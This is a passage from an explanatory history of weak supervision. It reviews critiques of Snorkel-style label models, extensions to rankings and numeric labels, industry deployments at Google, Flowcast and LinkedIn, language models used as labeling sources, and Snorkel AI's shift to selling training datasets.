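Researchers outside the Stanford group questioned whether a separate label model was a good idea. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) argued in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* that the label model's assumptions "rarely hold in practice". They listed three: that the user has specified the links correctly, that a source's errors fall randomly across data points, and that the votes contain all the information about the true label that the features do.

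Their alternative, WeaSEL, trains two neural networks together. The first uses a data point's features and the sources' votes to weight each source for that point, so a source can count for more where it is reliable. The weighted votes produce a label. The second network, the end model, predicts the label from the features alone. Training pushes each network's output toward the other's. The table shows the end models' average F1 scores over seven runs.

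| Task | Sources | Majority vote | Snorkel | Triplets, averaged | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news | 9 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Professors or teachers | 99 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 87.0 |
| Film reviews, few rules | 12 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.2 |
| Film reviews, many rules | 136 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Product reviews | 175 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 86.6 |

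The triplet method was meant to improve on a plain majority vote, but it did worse on four of the five tasks. Snorkel did worse than the majority vote on two. WeaSEL's largest reported lead over a label model was 6.1 points, on product reviews, where its lead over a majority vote was 2.4 points.

The team also tested copied sources in an experiment where one source was always right and the others were up to 2,000 copies of a single source that guessed at random. WeaSEL matched a model trained on the true labels, while Snorkel and the triplet methods did no better than chance. But those methods ran without information about the copying, because Snorkel's open-source software could not accept it and the triplet code failed to converge when the team supplied it. In practice, any user would notice 2,000 identical columns and delete them.

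These results show that label models can lose to simpler and more flexible methods, but they don't show how often each assumption fails. In one experiment, the team stopped WeaSEL from using the features to set the weights, and its scores usually fell, but by no more than 1.2 points. This suggests that ignoring the features explains only a small part of the label models' losses.

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) found in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that modeling the links between sources can make results worse. They wrote 135 word-based rules for film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They then used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as the rule for "not worth" correcting the rule for "worth", and added them to the label model. The first few helped slightly at best. Adding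 more than a handful lowered the end model's ROC-AUC, a ranking measure, by up to 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with ignoring dependencies.

Varma and colleagues, by contrast, had found that modeling dependencies improved results on their four tasks. The two studies used different rules and different kinds of dependency, and the 2021 experiments tested the earlier structure-learning method, not robust PCA. Still, the 2021 results weaken the case for a more realistic label model. The independence assumption is often false, as the critics say, but a model that includes dependencies has more to estimate and can perform worse than one that wrongly assumes independence. Rühling Cachay and colleagues advised users to start without dependencies and to compare label models on a small labeled set.

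WeaSEL users must retrain the end model every time they change a rule, and the two networks can converge to a useless solution if trained too long. The team suggested using a fast label model while writing the rules and switching to WeaSEL afterwards.

### Rankings, numbers and other labels

By 2021 Sala had his own group at Wisconsin, which worked on the limit he would describe in the talk. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the label model to any type of label for which one can measure the distance between two answers. Two rankings, for instance, are close if they put most pairs of items in the same order. Without such a measure, Snorkel would have to treat each ranking of five films as one of 120 unrelated classes, and swapping two neighboring films would count as an error as large as reversing the whole list.

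In the new model, a source is less likely to give an answer the farther it is from the true one, and this probability falls faster for better sources. To estimate source quality, the method turns each answer into a list of numbers. For example, a ranking of five films becomes ten ±1 entries, one for each pair of films. The triplet method can then work on each entry separately.

Estimation is even easier with numerical labels. If three sources make independent errors that average zero, the average squared difference between two sources is the sum of their error variances. If that average is 5 for the first and second sources, 10 for the first and third, and 13 for the second and third, the variances are 1, 4 and 9. The label model then takes a weighted average of the sources, with weights proportional to 1, 1/4 and 1/9, whereas the equivalent of a majority vote would be a plain average.

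The guarantees are weaker for rankings than for numbers. For numbers, the error shrinks at the same rate as in MeTaL, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. For rankings, it takes sixteen times as much, and the theorem allows only two possible true rankings. The ranking experiments also used a simplified version of the algorithm.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on films, using scores from other review sites as sources. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

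| Training labels | Ranking error | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of true labels | 0.247 | 0.271 |
| 50% of true labels | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| All true labels | 0.228 | 0.211 |
| Three good sources, equal weights | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| Three good sources, learned weights | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| Three good and three bad sources, equal weights | 0.250 | not reported |
| Three good and three bad sources, learned weights | 0.244 | not reported |

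For predicting ratings, learned weights did nearly as well as using half of the true labels and clearly better than a plain average. For rankings, three good sources matched the full set of true labels, but learning their weights did not improve the result. When the team added three bad sources, learned weights prevented only about 30% of the resulting loss in performance, and the IMDb score alone did better, at 0.229.

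The group also combined off-the-shelf parsers, programs that map the grammatical structure of sentences. On three of four datasets, the combination beat the best single parser by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. On the fourth, it was 0.3 points worse.

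## Use in industry and the arrival of language models, 2019–2026

Companies took up Snorkel's labeling functions more readily than the label models Sala helped develop. In one well-documented case, Google engineers tried a version of Snorkel on three classification tasks. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), which Sala did not co-write, describes this version. The team presented it at a database conference in 2019.

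### Google's Snorkel DryBell

In the first Snorkel projects, users mostly wrote their rules from scratch. Users at Google could also use models, databases and rules that other teams had built.

One team needed a classifier to find content on a certain topic. The team already maintained more than 100 such classifiers, each with its own training set. A developer wrote ten labeling functions for 684,000 unlabeled items. Some functions checked the web addresses an item linked to, and others used Google's software for finding names in text. An existing topic model was too coarse to recognize the topic but good at ruling items out.

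The same team also had to update a product classifier after Google widened the category to include accessories and parts. Items correctly labeled as outside the old category might now belong in the new one, so the team would have had to relabel or discard all its negative examples. Instead, one developer wrote eight labeling functions to label 6.5 million items. One of them used Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, to translate keywords into ten languages.

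The third task was to detect certain events as they happened, using 140 sources. Google kept the details private.

Many of the sources were too slow, expensive or private to use in a live product. Weak supervision used them only to label the training data, and the end model learned to produce similar labels from signals that were practical to use there. On the two content tasks, adding these sources to simple pattern rules raised the end model's F1 score by 36% and 68%.

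DryBell's label model treated sources' errors as independent and gave each source one accuracy and one voting rate. Its fitting method was new, using gradient descent instead of Gibbs sampling. Bach and colleagues reported that this was twice as fast and easier to spread across many computers. They mentioned the MeTaL paper's matrix method only as an option that engineers could plug in.

Google published relative scores only. In the table, 100% is the F1 score of a classifier trained on the hand-labeled development set.

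| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labeled development examples | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| Label model alone | 93.9% | 102.7% |
| End model, equal weights for all sources | 109.0% | 103.2% |
| End model, learned weights | 117.5% | 105.2% |
| Hand labels needed to match the last score | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |

Learning the weights improved the topic classifier by 7.7% and the product classifier by 1.9%. Positive examples were rare, with about 95 in the topic test set and 190 in the product test set, so the smaller gain could be due to a few items.

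The figure of 12,000 hand labels is odd, because the team already had 14,000 and got a lower score by training on them. The labels for the two comparisons may have come from different samples. Either way, weak supervision on the product task replaced roughly as many hand labels as the developers had used to build it, which is a much weaker result than the one on the topic task.

On the events task, DryBell found 58% more events than a baseline that counted an event as positive if any source did, which is a cruder method than a majority vote. Engineers also used the estimated accuracies to identify poor sources, which they then fixed or removed.

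### Other companies and the open-source library

Ratner, Hancock and Ré (2018) reported in *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0* that more than 35 major organizations were using Snorkel, with applications from advertising fraud to medical diagnosis. *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*, a retrospective from Ré's lab, Hazy Research, thanks partners at Apple and at Google's Ads, Gmail and YouTube teams, and says that readers have probably used products built on these ideas. Both statements come from the project's own researchers. They are evidence that the general approach spread, but not that these companies ran MeTaL or FlyingSquid.

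At the company Flowcast, Toran, Van Der Walt and colleagues used the open-source Snorkel library to sort bank transactions into categories such as rent and telephone bills (*Scalable and Weakly Supervised Bank Transaction Classification*, 2023). Some of their labeling functions searched the transaction text, while others detected payments that recurred about every 15 or 31 days. Checking which transactions the functions labeled exposed mistakes. For example, a search for "ford", meant to find car payments, also matched "afford".

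Toran and colleagues noted that the library still assumed sources were independent, unlike MeTaL, which could model dependencies between them. They also found that the predicted probabilities did not change when a rule abstained, even if that rule could only vote for one class.

Transaction categories form a hierarchy, a structure MeTaL was designed to handle. Ratner, Hancock and Ré had imagined going further and using one central model for tens or hundreds of an organization's tasks. Toran and colleagues instead chose a separate yes/no classifier for each category, so they could add a category without changing the ones they had finished.

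Their system performed as well as Plaid, a large provider of banking data, on categories where Plaid's labels were already accurate, and beat it by an average of 20 points on harder ones. The test labels were imperfect because often only the customer knew what a payment was for. The team also got better results by rounding the label model's probabilities to 0 or 1 before training the end model, which discards the confidence information that data programming was meant to pass on.

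A user asked in *LabelModel with LFs dependencies*, a discussion on Snorkel's GitHub page, whether the library would add support for dependencies between sources. The maintainers had no plans to do so at the time. They said that the code for the multi-task paper was in maintenance mode and that the core team was busy with the company, but they left the request open.

### How many hand labels it saves

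Weak supervision is only worthwhile if it takes less work than labeling enough examples by hand. In 2023, Dawei Zhu and colleagues argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers had overestimated its benefits. Many methods used a small set of correctly labeled examples for tuning, and training directly on those examples often worked better.

Sala's group replied at NeurIPS in 2024 with *Stronger Than You Think*. The group suspected that existing benchmarks were too easy and often used poor labeling functions. It built a new benchmark, BoxWrench, with more classes, less balanced data and tasks requiring expert knowledge. The data included customers' banking questions, relations between chemicals and proteins, and the same commands in several languages. The team used the commands to test whether labeling functions written for one language could be reused in another. In many settings, ordinary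 training needed more than 1,000 hand labels to match weak supervision.

Saving a thousand labels matters when each one needs an expert, but many companies can afford that many. LinkedIn instead used its hand labels to measure the accuracy of the sources. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) described a system for improving the company's job search. LinkedIn had trained its ranking model on users' clicks and applications, which are a poor guide to relevance because people dismiss suitable jobs for many reasons and some apply for almost any job.

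LinkedIn's staff took about 1,500 searches and labeled the top three results of each as extremely irrelevant or not. Vasudevan then wrote ten labeling functions. One checked whether a job was more than one level of seniority away from the user, and another checked whether its industry fitted the job title in the search. The 4,500 hand labels showed directly how often each function gave each answer for relevant and irrelevant jobs. The system then computed the probability *p* that a job was irrelevant. It combined the functions as if they were independent, much like the earlier odds calculation for three sources.

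It used that probability to adjust the existing training label *y*:

new label = (1 − *p*)*y* + *p* *y*ₚ

Here *y*ₚ is the label for an irrelevant result. If an application counts as 1, an irrelevant result counts as 0, and *p* is 0.7, the new label is 0.3.

Vasudevan calculated that about 400 labels are enough to estimate a source's voting rate to within five percentage points. This fits the earlier finding by Chen, Sala and colleagues that a small labeled set can be as useful as a very large unlabeled one for estimating accuracies. A company with 4,500 labels therefore has little reason to infer accuracies from agreement alone.

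The new ranking model scored 34% to 42% better when judged by the system's own labels, which mainly confirms that it learned to reproduce those labels. The results from live use are better evidence. Positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11%, and job sessions rose by 0.8%. An earlier variant had improved relevance but reduced revenue, so the final version did not change the labels of advertised jobs.

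### Language models as sources

Vasudevan planned to try language models as labeling functions. Sala and colleagues had already combined such models' answers in *Ask Me Anything*, a paper led by Simran Arora at Stanford and presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. At the time, small changes in a prompt's wording could change a model's answer, and users spent a lot of effort searching for the best wording. The team instead used several imperfect prompts and treated each one as a source.

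The method first has the language model turn a task into open questions. Given the statement "John went to the park", for example, the model might generate the question "Who went to the park?" instead of judging whether the statement is true. The team had found that models answered open questions more reliably. Several versions of the prompt each produce an answer, which becomes a vote on the true label. The prompts differed in accuracy and tended to make the same mistakes, so the team used weak supervision to combine the votes.

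Across several families of open models, this raised performance by an average of 10.2% over a standard prompt with a few worked examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. But this comparison doesn't measure the value of the label model alone, because GPT-3 had only the standard prompt and part of the gain came from asking better questions. The models are also long out of date.

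Language models can also learn from each other's labels, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform it. At ICLR in 2025, Changho Shin, John Cooper and Sala attributed this to examples that contain both an easy pattern the weaker model can recognize and a harder one the stronger model can learn.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses language models to find mistakes in benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a model can turn an ordinary question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each question comes with a reference answer, and many of those answers are wrong. The team checked 200 random questions from the BIRD benchmark and found errors in 34%.

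SALUS has four language models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write queries for each question. It then applies 44 labeling functions to the question. Some compare the results of the models' queries with those of the reference query. Others compare the structure of the queries or check the reference query against the wording of the question. For instance, if a question begins with "how many", the reference query should usually produce a count.

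Snorkel's label model combines the votes. SALUS keeps the 250 questions labeled most confidently as correct and the 250 labeled most confidently as wrong, and uses them to learn which language model to trust for each kind of query. The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong reference answers. The larger set is the random sample plus other known errors.

| Method | All 298 checked questions | Random sample of 200 |
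|---|---|---|
| Best single language model | 86.2 | 76.1 |
| Majority vote of the four models | 89.0 | 78.4 |
| Label model alone | 89.0 | 80.3 |
| Full SALUS system | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Full system, trained without the test questions | 89.6 | 82.2 |

The label model and its 44 functions did no better than a majority vote of the four language models on the larger set, and only 1.9 points better on the random sample. The later step, learning when to trust each model, added more. The comparison with the majority vote changes both the inputs and their weighting, because the label model combines 44 functions and the vote only four verdicts. Comparing the label model with an equally weighted vote of the same 44 functions would be a better test of whether learning their accuracies helps.

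Correlated sources are still a problem. Zhou and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce shared errors, but OpenAI made two of the four, and many of the labeling functions depend on the same four sets of queries. When the database contained inconsistent data, all four models worked from the same flawed records, and SALUS found only four of seven errors. The paper describes its label model as learning the correlations between functions, but Snorkel's open-source library does not model them.

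SALUS estimated that, across all the development questions, about 37% of the reference answers in BIRD and 27% in Spider, another widely used benchmark, were wrong. At BIRD's error rate, the top system on the leaderboard was statistically indistinguishable from the next 20.

### Snorkel AI's change of business

Members of the Stanford group founded Snorkel AI in 2019. Greylock, an early investor, names the co-founders as Alex Ratner, Chris Ré, Paroma Varma, Braden Hancock and Henry Ehrenberg. Sala was not a co-founder, but he worked with the company as a research scientist alongside his post at Wisconsin and later became its chief scientist.

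The company's first product was Snorkel Flow, software that helped businesses label their own data with the methods developed at Stanford. By August 2021 investors valued it at $1 billion, as Vanian (2021) reported in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*. In May 2025 the company announced another $100 million in funding at a valuation of $1.3 billion, according to Chowdhry (2025) in *Snorkel AI*.

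Later that year Snorkel AI changed its business from selling labeling software to selling finished datasets. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, describes products for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from feedback on the result. Tens of thousands of human experts help write the tasks. The company also supplies grading criteria, which can be several pages long, and simulated work environments, such as a programmer's computer, for models to practice in.

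The company also evaluates models. Its *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 71% of 26 difficult coding tasks on a single attempt, up from 53% for the previous version.

The new business grew quickly. In September 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Ratner, its chief executive, put annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $375 million. A year earlier it had been about $20 million, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

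The company now sells something different, so this growth is not evidence that label models work. Human judgment remains a large part of the product. According to the notes to a 2026 interview with Ratner on the podcast Chain of Thought, review and labeling make up 40% to 50% of the company's data work. Ratner told Reuters that all the data AI laboratories use will need human involvement for the foreseeable future, as well as automation.

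It is unclear whether that automation includes a label model, since neither Deutscher's account nor Ratner's remarks to Reuters mention one. According to Deutscher, when two reviewers score the same answer differently, Snorkel AI treats this as a likely sign of inconsistent grading criteria and uses it to improve them. A label model would use the same disagreement to estimate how reliable each reviewer is, and the company could do both.
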